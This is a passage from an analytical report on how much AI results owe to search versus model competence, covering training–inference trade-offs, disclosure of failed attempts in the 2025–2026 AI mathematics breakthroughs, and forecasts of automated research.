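Ord's figures also use only one order, with training added first. The other order would give Claude 3.5 about 30 times as many tokens before any reasoning training, and nobody has measured how much it would gain. If it gained nothing, because it had never learned to use a long chain of reasoning, the share for longer reasoning on MATH, averaged over both orders, would fall from 82% to 41%. Ord similarly says that the training unlocked the longer chains. The 82% is therefore a good guide to what users pay for at each question, but it doesn't reliably show what would have happened without the training.

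In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) made a broader estimate by combining benchmark scores with the price of running each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how fast scores improved over time, then repeated the calculation with the cost of running the benchmark held fixed. Holding cost fixed cut the estimated rate of improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by much less on competition mathematics and on the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scores on those last two benchmarks gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of each answer.

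Higher spending is only a rough measure of search, though. A larger model costs more per token, so some of the extra money paid for competence. The software result also comes from just 19 models.

### Exchange rates between training and search

Another approach is to measure how much search it takes to replace a given amount of training, rather than assign each a percentage of the credit. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards of different sizes, then let saved versions search 1 to 512 positions before each move. On the largest board, using ten times as much training compute allowed search compute to be cut by a factor of about 15 at the same level of play, until the search was down to a single position.

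Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and suggests that it did not because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

For language models, the standard early comparison is by Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*. They gave a small Google model extra computation on competition mathematics and compared it with a model about 14 times as large that answered once. To make the totals equal, they had to count training as well as use. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and both models train on the same data, the smaller one can multiply its computation per answer by

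M + 3(M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. The 3 appears because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. For M = 14, the multiplier is about 258 when R is 0.16 and about 16 when R is 22, the lowest and highest values that Snell and colleagues tested. A model that will answer few questions can therefore afford far more search on each.

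The extra search generally beat the larger model on easy and medium questions and when R was low, while the larger model generally won on hard questions or when R was high. On the hardest questions, extra search helped very little at any budget. The comparison somewhat favoured search, because Snell and colleagues chose the search method for each level of difficulty and did not count the 2,048 attempts per question that they used to measure difficulty. They also increased the model's size without giving it more training data, which is not the best use of a training budget.

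In a 2023 survey, summarised in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated as a rule of thumb that each technique they examined could reduce either training or inference computation by about one order of magnitude while increasing the other by somewhat more than one. They expected search to save much more training computation on tasks where answers can be checked automatically. There, six extra orders of magnitude of inference computation might replace three of training.

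Newer measurements are close to the rule of thumb. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best ones in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models with about 10²⁵ training operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth of that training needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. (The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its own figures imply 1.16.)

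That figure counts tokens, and a token from a larger model takes more computation. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as it does under a common rule for efficient training, the models with less training would use only about 4.5 times as much computation to reach the same score. The groups also differ in more than training compute. If the models with more training tend to be newer, better methods could explain part of their advantage.

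Ruiloba Portilla also made a cleaner comparison between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had nine times the training compute, and both ran at three levels of reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, while on tau2-bench the smaller one gained more. A single exchange rate between training compute and tokens would therefore be misleading for these two models.

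The kind of training also matters. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves results only about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. The extra reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first, because it used a tiny part of the total training compute. The estimate rests partly on OpenAI charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and on comparisons between successive models that may have differed in other ways.

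These rates may not hold at all when the verifier is good and the problems are within the model's reach. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, guided by a reward model that scored each step, beat a model with 405 billion on the competition problems in MATH-500. The reward model is itself a trained network, so comparing the two solvers' sizes leaves out some of the smaller system's competence. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) supports the general pattern with a mathematical analysis of a simplified setting, in which extra attempts are a better use of computation than extra training if the reward model is accurate and the task is easy enough.

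### Models built to be searched

Developers may also train a model differently if they expect to use it for search. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked out the best size and amount of training for a model that will make many attempts. They fixed one budget for training and another for answering, so that a model half the size could make twice as many attempts. They then fitted curves to results from 106 small models and chose the size and amount of training with the best predicted pass@k.

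The best choice was a much smaller model than usual, trained on far more than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. Models the researchers trained this way outperformed models trained at the customary ratio. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and pass@k assumes a perfect verifier, so the best size could be different for a frontier model with an imperfect verifier.

This complicates any attempt to measure competence by removing search. If a developer chose a small model because it planned to make a thousand attempts, the model's single-attempt score understates what the developer could have achieved with the same training budget. A fairer baseline would be the model with the best single-attempt score that the developer could have trained on that budget.

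### Search inside a single attempt

Reasoning models make the division harder still, because they can search within a single attempt. Suppose a model tries 20 approaches in one long attempt, each with an independent 5% chance of working, and recognises a correct solution when it finds one. It succeeds 64% of the time. If we count attempts, competence (p) is 0.64 and there was no search, but if we count approaches, it is only 0.05 and most of the success comes from search. Both counts are right, and in either case the model's ability to recognise a correct solution is part of its competence.

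That ability can be the weak point. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its own answers in sequence, but it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. They therefore used a vote or a separate verifier to choose among all the answers in the sequence. With this selection step, the model did best on easy questions when it used all its compute for successive revisions. On harder questions, a mixture of revisions and fresh starts often worked best.

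We can't tell how a model uses extra tokens just from how its scores rise with them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that scores for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, rose in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computation, but so do scores from repeated independent sampling over much of its range. The chart is therefore weak evidence that o1 reasoned any more efficiently than brute search. Comparing one long attempt with many short ones that use the same total number of tokens would be much more informative.

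A longer program takes more tokens to write, so some extra tokens are not search. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a model spends $3 on a task that would cost $100 with human labor, and $30 on one that would cost $1,000. The larger task took ten times as many tokens, but the fraction is still 3%, so there is no sign of extra search. If the model spent $300 on the larger task, the fraction would be 30%, and heavier search would be a likely explanation. Redwood Research acknowledges that human cost is an imperfect measure of a task's size, because some tasks are hard for people and easy for models.

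Training also makes search and competence harder to separate, because search during training can become competence later, as it did in AlphaGo Zero. Experiments on the finished system can't measure how much search went into making it, so researchers who divide credit between the two should state that they are counting only search at the time of use.

### A protocol for testing claims about credit

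A developer can test a claim about credit by running the combinations of model and search budget that most announcements leave out. The basic experiment fills in a table like the first one in this section, with a row for each of at least two models and a column for each of several budgets. The result for the older model with the full search budget is especially useful, because without it readers may not be able to tell whether a gain came from the better model or the larger search. If the developer publishes every cell, readers can calculate the shares using whichever order and scale they prefer.

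The budgets should match in tokens as well as attempts, since a guided system's attempts can be several times as long as independent ones. Cost is also worth reporting, because small and large models differ in price per token. For reasoning models, the experiment should vary the limit on the length of each attempt, so that search within an attempt shows up as a change in budget.

The next step is to change the verifier while keeping the attempts the same. Scoring the attempts with the best available check gives the coverage, and choosing one at random shows what the model achieves without selection. In the invented example, much of the apparent gain from search depends on the verifier making no errors. Replacing the perfect verifier with one that accepts 1% of wrong answers cuts the strong model's success with 1,000 attempts from 99.996% to about 50%, and the weak model's from 9.5% to about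 1%.

The search budget should also include failed runs, abandoned runs and earlier trials on the same problem. If a team runs a search of 1,000 attempts twenty times and reports only the one run that succeeded, it has made 20,000 attempts, and the limit on what brute search could have contributed rises from 10 bits to about 14. If the team chose which problem to announce after seeing the results, it should also report how many problems it tried.

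The developer should list people's contributions separately, covering the choice of problem, the formulation, the starting program, any hints in the prompt and any corrections. A change in formulation can matter more than the whole search, so where possible the developer should repeat the experiment without the most important human inputs. Otherwise the developer will credit the model with ideas that came from the prompt.

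In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend similar disclosures for claims about training, including the base model, the verifier, the search method and the budget for answering. They warn that a higher score may reflect a change in how the test was run rather than a better model. For example, a score from extending one attempt measures something different from a score from sampling many attempts.

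The full experiment is often too expensive for the problems people care about most. Measuring a p of 0.0001 takes tens of thousands of attempts, and a single success on an open problem provides almost no information about p. A developer can instead run the experiment on easier problems of the same kind, where even the weaker model sometimes succeeds, and report how the balance between search and competence shifts as the problems get harder. For the open problem, the developer can still publish the total number of attempts and what an earlier model achieved with the same budget.

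## What the AI discoveries of 2025 and 2026 owe to search

In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and computer science. Their developers published the proofs but usually disclosed much less about the search that produced them. A developer can search by making many attempts at one problem, or by trying many problems and announcing the ones its model solves.

Suppose one company makes 1,000 attempts at a single conjecture and proves it once, while another makes one attempt at each of 1,000 conjectures and proves one of them. The first company's model probably has a success rate of around 0.1% per attempt on its conjecture, and repeated attempts made up for that low rate. The second company's model may be able to prove the same conjecture every time and never prove any of the others. In that case, the search found a problem the model could already solve reliably.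 The second company can truthfully announce that its model succeeded on the first attempt, but this doesn't show how well the model will do on the next conjecture.

### A list of problems fixed in advance

A developer can't report only its successes if someone else has published the full list of problems. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published such a list, First Proof, with ten research questions they had solved but whose solutions they had kept private. The rules barred human mathematical help. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten on February 14 and, after hearing from experts, judged that at least five had a high chance of being correct.

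Ten questions are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since five successes are compatible with any true rate from about 19% to 81%. But the number of failed attempts is public, which is unusual for an AI result in mathematics.

But First Proof did not limit the search on each question. OpenAI's models worked for a week with feedback from experts, and the company later published sample prompts that imitate its staff's manual exchanges with the models. The ten proofs were therefore not simply first attempts. People also had to check the proofs by reading them, which made verification weaker than with a proof checker. OpenAI first thought its answer to problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and others analysed the proof.

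The First Proof organisers already had a proof for every question, so every question was within reach of existing methods. That may not be true of open problems, so a success rate on First Proof is weak evidence of the rate to expect on them.

### Ten results from an unknown number of problems

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an early version of its Astra model had solved or made major progress on ten long-standing problems. The results include new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the arguments and then wrote each one in Lean. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

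Reports differ on the cost. OpenAI puts "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000, at the prices of its Sol model. This wording describes a total for all ten problems, or an average of $200 each, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) read it as just under $2,000 per problem. Both figures are small for problems that, in the description Willison quotes, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

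The more serious uncertainty, which Willison also pointed out, is how many problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI called the ten results a selection and did not say how many attempts failed. The mathematician Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems (Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*). If OpenAI spent $200 on each, the total was $100,000, or $10,000 per published result. On Willison's reading of the price, the total was $1 million, or $100,000 per published result.

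Calegari did not know how reliable the rumour's source was. A reader of the blog had heard that OpenAI was holding back many other results. If so, ten successes out of 500 would understate the model's success rate. The rumour is therefore a better guide to the size of the search than to the model's ability.

OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 also came from trying a group of problems. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company saying it was testing a general-purpose model on "a collection of Erdős problems". OpenAI had not built the model to search through proof strategies or to work on this problem. That makes an elaborate search over attempts less likely, but the larger the collection was, the less surprising one success is.

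These announcements also lack a baseline showing what existing models could do on the same problems. Zvi remarks in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody outside the company knew how far Astra had moved beyond Sol or Anthropic's Fable in mathematics. Astra may have mainly made the ten proofs cheaper, if Sol could have found them for $20,000, or it may have made them possible, if Sol would have failed even with a million dollars.

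### Four thousand problems, mostly with one prompt each

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

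The yield depends on what counts as a success. According to figures collected in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. It had solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results at the time. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so the checks before publication had missed some errors.

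Selective announcements can make a weak model look strong when it has a handful of successes, but selection can't produce 372 of them. The expected number of successes is the sum of the model's probabilities of success on all the problems tried. If partial progress counts as success, the average probability must therefore have been close to 9%, which is a remarkable level of competence on open research problems.

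A single prompt can still start a long search. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. With that much computing, a model can try and abandon many ideas within one attempt, but a search with thousands of agents uses far more.

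If the failed problems used as much computing as the solved ones, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, around eleven times the cost of the successful attempt alone. The cost including failures is the one to budget for when any new theorem will do. Neither figure reliably predicts the cost of a particular theorem, because its probability of success, p, may be far from the average.

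The yield also doesn't show how much luck was involved, though running the same prompts again would help to show this. At one extreme, the model would solve the same 372 problems every time and no others, so a second run would add nothing. At the other, it had a 9.3% chance on every problem, so only about 35 of the second run's successes would be repeats, and the total would rise from 372 to about 709. The truth is probably in between, since p varies enormously within the problem sets that researchers have measured. The closer it is to the first extreme, the less OpenAI would gain from more attempts.

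The most striking result in the release doesn't fit the one-prompt description. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, states that all the important zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width, however narrow. Leech and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the proof did not come from the standard procedure, and they infer that it took much more than three hours of computing.

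Some results also depend on others in the release. The model proved that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The proof uses two other new results from the same collection, so the total work behind it includes the work on those results. Trying many problems therefore also helped by producing tools for harder ones, a benefit that a simple count of successes doesn't measure.

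OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, along with statistics on the computing used and the problems tried. Leech and colleagues found that only those ten results came with their prompts. For the other 362, outsiders can't check how much the prompts suggested about the method or the expected answer.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 involved a far larger search on a single problem. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. It was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). OpenAI's system proved that the speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

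OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. After hearing a rumour on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved, the company set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones and several other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Two versions asked for a proof that flows stay smooth, and two asked for a proof that they can break down. About 100 agents then solved a related problem, breakdown in the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. The Euler equations describe fluids with no viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion.

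After this success, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's Codex tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

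The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens spent on all the problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which implies $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes work. The internal model may have cost more or less to run.

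The pass@k formula assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply to this guided search, in which the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and later agents built on earlier findings. People supplied no proof, according to OpenAI, but they decided which problem deserved more effort, which partial result to build on and when to combine the groups' ideas. The rumour was also useful because it suggested that problems at this level had become solvable, which matters when an attempt costs millions of dollars.

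OpenAI's account does not establish that the proof needed 10,000 agents. Running them for 88 hours is equivalent to running one agent for about 100 years, so some of the agents may only have made the run faster. A repeat with 1,000 agents, or with an older model and the same 10,000 agents, would show more about how much the search and the model each contributed, though the change of model during OpenAI's run would still complicate the comparison.

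### Famous problems with smaller searches

Anthropic's 3-SAT result, published in October 2026, shows that a famous problem can sometimes be solved without a search of this size. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, with three variables in each condition. The task is to find values that satisfy all the conditions. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of steps must grow exponentially with n for any method, though possibly more slowly than 2ⁿ. Anthropic's model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential.

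In Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input, according to the paper's provenance statement. Researchers then worked with the model to improve the presentation, and the result has a Lean proof. The search used about 1/9,000 as many tokens as the Navier–Stokes search. At the GPT-6 Astra prices that Willison used, 14 million tokens would cost $700.

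The provenance statement does not give the number of other runs or other problems that Anthropic tried, so the 14 million tokens cover only the successful run. But Anthropic notes that an OpenAI model independently produced a similar result at about the same time. Two successes so close together would be unlikely if each model had only a tiny chance of success. Both models may instead have become competent enough that the problem was fairly easy for them. The companies may also have tried the same problem many times, or followed the same clue in recent research.

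Anthropic reported its failures more fully in its work on the Riemann zeta function. An employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and Anthropic reports that none worked. When prompted to try again, the model spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which worked in much more depth and found a new lower bound. Together, the two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

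If the 650 ideas had been independent attempts with equal odds, their failure would suggest that p, the chance of success per idea, was less than about 0.5%. But the second session investigated its ideas in greater depth, which probably changed p. The goal also changed, from proving the Riemann hypothesis to a weaker result, so the search had many more ways to succeed than the original request suggests.

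An AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a useful test case because its verifier is simple. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A single map that meets this condition but sends two different inputs to the same output is enough to refute the conjecture, and ordinary algebra software can check both properties.

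The mathematician Terence Tao judged it unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample, even though candidates can be checked quickly and reliably. The number of possible maps helps explain why. With three variables and degrees up to 7, each of the three polynomials has 120 possible terms. Even if every coefficient must be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10¹⁷² maps. A system needs some way to narrow the search, whether from mathematical understanding or from feedback on earlier candidates. Tao's judgement rules out blind search as a plausible explanation, but not a long search by a skilled model.

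In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, describes the announcement as partly a record of interaction between man and machine. Alpöge had an unusual record of proving new theorems with AI. Calegari could not tell how much of this came from skill in using the systems and how much from better models and more computing, but supposed it was some of both. Here the person's skill is a third factor, alongside search and model competence, that a comparison of token counts would miss.

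The table compares the disclosures for the five cases where the developer described the search or the set of problems in most detail.

| Results | Search per solved problem | Problems tried | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, at least 5 questions | Not disclosed (a week of work in total) | 10 | Expert readers |
| Ten Astra results | About $200 on average | Not disclosed | Lean |
| October release, 372 problems | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro on average | About 4,000 | Lean for 42% at the time |
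| Navier–Stokes | About 130 billion tokens | Six Millennium problems and several others | Lean |
| 3-SAT | 14 million tokens | Not disclosed | Lean |

### Why so many problems fell in one year

Scale partly explains the number of results, since a company that tries 4,000 problems will announce more solutions than one that tries 40. But OpenAI's October results also required an average success rate of about 9%, and trying more problems doesn't raise that rate. Most of the results came from one prompt each, with little search per problem, so heavy search can't explain them either. The remaining explanations are what the model could do in one long attempt and how hard the problems really were.

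Some of the problems that AI solved in 2025 and 2026 may have been easier than their reputation suggested. Scientific American reports that AI companies keep finding conjectures whose proofs were within human reach. In the article, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that once a problem is known as hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, so it stays unsolved and keeps its reputation. The low costs of many AI solutions are consistent with this explanation.

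The best evidence against it is that AI has also solved problems that mathematicians write about often. "Quantifying the mathocalypse", which djbinder posted on LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Leech and colleagues report that the October release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI.

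However, a problem can be mentioned often without many people trying to solve it. Researchers often mentioned the Exponential Time Hypothesis because they wanted to see what followed from assuming it. Someone who expects a hypothesis to be true has little reason to spend years trying to refute it, so some famous problems may have received much less effort in one direction than their fame suggests. An AI system can be told to try both to prove and to refute a statement, as OpenAI's was for Navier–Stokes, with little risk to anyone's career.

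Another explanation is that AI recombines what people have already published. Scientific American describes one AI proof that combined methods people had tried before and got a little more out of them. Leech and colleagues report that the paper on the zeta function's zeros describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The 3-SAT paper has 92 references, including a 2024 proof by Björklund and Kaski that two conjectures about computation and algebra can't both be true. A solver who knows the literature can use results like that to decide where to look.

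Recombining known methods still takes competence. Thousands of mathematicians had access to the same papers, and choosing two methods out of thousands and making them fit can be most of the work. The zeta-function proof, for example, takes 199 pages. But a model trained on centuries of published mathematics has a much higher p than it would without it, so some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote that mathematics.

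Recombination also doesn't explain every result. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought that the proof invents a completely new construction. Aaronson expects mathematicians to find clever, reusable new ideas in all 372 groups of papers. One expert's reading of one proof is better evidence of originality than a general impression of hundreds.

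Missing citations make it harder to tell how much was new, because they can make a small step look like a large one. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) note in *oai-math-revised* that OpenAI's papers can be hard to understand and can omit relevant citations. In an extreme case, the whole solution may already exist. eWeek recalls the backlash in October 2025 after OpenAI researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5 that turned out to be solutions the model had found in published papers. That was also a success of search, but the model was searching proofs that people had already written and checked.

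The dispute over Navier–Stokes concerns work that was not yet public. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was related to research by Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had shown that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) reports that Buckmaster maintains OpenAI took up their method after hearing of this work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release. It acknowledges that the pair proved the forced Euler result first, but points out that its own Euler result has no outside force and a very different proof. OpenAI considers it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but can't rule it out.

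The proof is correct whoever is right, but the search deserves more credit if the agents started with only published mathematics, because they then had to find the whole route themselves. Even a short hint about the method could have saved them a large part of the search, and it is impossible to tell from a token count whether they had one.

If AI succeeds mainly through brute search, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results. Many counterexamples are single objects that a program can check in seconds, so a system can try millions of candidates, as AlphaEvolve did with constructions for other problems. A general proof has to cover every case, and before formal proof checkers became practical, an expert might have needed months to check one.

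Counterexamples are a minority of the AI results. Leech and colleagues count 78 among the 372 October results, or 21%. In djbinder's analysis of the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade. These figures are evidence against the idea that AI solves only problems that can be settled by a lucky find. They are weaker evidence against a large role for search in general, because Lean now makes general proofs quick to check too, and because a counterexample can need as much theory as a proof.

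The most plausible explanation for most of the October results is therefore a competent model applied once to a great many problems, some of them easier than people had thought. The Navier–Stokes proof is different because OpenAI spent thousands of times as much on that one problem and people guided the search while it ran. The Astra and 3-SAT results appear closer in cost to the October ones, but we can't tell how unusual these successes were without knowing the number of failures.

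### Searching for flaws in many targets

In software security, the whole method is often to search many targets. A security team can write one generic prompt asking a model to find a flaw, run it on thousands of programs, and collect the results. The team can confirm many of the flaws with a crash or a working attack. It doesn't need to succeed on any particular program, since each serious flaw is worth finding wherever it is.

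Suppose a run costs $50 and has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in any given program. Running the prompt once on each of 1,000 programs costs $50,000 and finds about ten flaws, at $5,000 each. A team that needs a flaw in one specific program would need about 300 runs, costing $15,000, for a 95% chance of success. That estimate assumes that every program has the same odds. If only ten of the 1,000 programs have a flaw that the model can find, the broad search still finds about ten, but a team that has chosen one of the other 990 will find nothing, however much it spends.

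Failures therefore matter less to someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible, because the total cost and the number of flaws found are enough to judge whether the search was worthwhile. But the owner of a single program has to care a great deal about failures, since a clean result is reassuring only if the model usually finds flaws when they exist.

OpenAI's October run resembled the broad search, with one prompt for most problems and no need to solve any particular one. The attempt on Navier–Stokes became more like an attack on a specific program once staff had committed most of the agents to it. Security research can also take this form. Anthropic first used Claude to find errors in how several major code libraries implemented encryption, then to find mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves. Willison reports that the work on cryptographic weaknesses used $100,000 of tokens,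 and that the prompts included instructions to skip the low-hanging fruit and do proper research, which directed the search away from the easy targets where a generic prompt does best.

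## Forecasting automated research

Forecasts of automated research depend on whether AI's contribution comes mainly from search or from competence. A research team has to repeat the search on every new problem, and each further gain takes more attempts than the last. If failures fall as k^(−0.3), where k is the number of attempts, each halving of the failures takes about ten times as many attempts. Search also needs a verifier that is practical to run many times. A developer trains a more competent model once, and the improvement carries over to later problems, including some whose solutions take a lot of time or money to check.

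If AI research is speeding up because laboratories run more agents on the same kinds of problem, the speed-up should fade as the easy improvements run out. It could continue if the cause is increasingly capable models, and each improvement could then help produce the next.

### The apple-picking model

Two METR researchers, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. AI agents pick quickly but can reach only the lowest apples, which make up a share λ of the total. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find unpicked apples, then

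apples remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people pick. In this report's terms, x_A is the search budget and λ is part of the agents' competence.

As long as λ·r_A is greater than r_H, the first dollar is better spent on agents. Their returns then fall as the low apples disappear. An extra dollar spent on agents picks r_A times the remaining low apples, while a dollar spent on people picks r_H times all the remaining apples. The two are equal when spending on agents reaches

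threshold = (1/r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)·r_H)]

After that, every further dollar should go to people.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and pick them at ten times the human rate, so λ = 0.4, r_A = 10 and r_H = 1. The ratio inside the logarithm is 3.6/0.6 = 6, and the threshold is ln 6 divided by 10, or about 0.18. At that point the agents have picked five-sixths of the apples they can reach. Two-thirds of all the apples remain, nearly all of them out of the agents' reach, so spending shifts back to people.

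The example also shows why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. With a budget of 0.5, agents alone do about as well as people alone, leaving 60.3% of the apples compared with 60.7%. With a budget of 1, agents still leave 60.0%, while people leave 36.8%.

Once the agents have reached the threshold, a better model helps much more than extra search. Spending another 0.18 on the same agents would lower the share of apples remaining from 66.7% to 61.1%, while spending it on new agents that can reach 60% of the apples would lower the share to 44.4%.

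Under this model, each generation of agents gives research a one-time jump. The agents' work in the example saves about 0.41 units of human spending. If people spend one unit a year, this puts research about five months ahead, and progress then continues at the old human rate. Many other models of automated research assume that AI multiplies researchers' productivity or replaces them, and in those models the speedup persists.

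The model simplifies by setting a sharp limit on which problems the agents can solve. On the problem sets discussed earlier, p varied widely, and for many problems it was tiny but not zero. Agents would keep making progress on such problems, though with more and more attempts, instead of stopping at a fixed limit. The model also leaves out the help that AI gives to human researchers and the cost of computing for experiments.

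Cunningham and Shetty extend the model to agents that improve their own successors. They assume that a new generation's reach rises in proportion to the apples picked so far, once a minimum number has been picked. Let β be that proportion and f(λ) the density of apples at the top of the agents' current reach. A small increase Δ in reach lets the agents pick f(λ)·Δ more apples, which raises the next generation's reach by β·f(λ)·Δ. Progress can therefore sustain itself without people if

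β · f(λ) > 1

If the product stays at 1.2, each gain is 20% larger than the one before. If it stays at 0.8, the gains shrink, and their total is only five times the first. The product can change as the agents improve, so early acceleration may not last. Cunningham and Shetty present this version as a proof of concept and don't use it to predict a date.

### How far agents got in early 2026

Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of how much professional labour agents could match on a well-studied optimisation problem in March 2026. They give about one week in the introduction and around a month in a later passage. They base the longer estimate on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. The fourfold difference matters little to their argument that agents soon run out of improvements, but it would matter a lot to a forecast extrapolated from either figure.

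One of their main examples is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edited the code for training a small language model and tested each change with about five minutes of training on one chip. Over about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together. These cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. Most were small adjustments to existing settings. Some only changed the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a training run, so part of the measured gain may have been luck.

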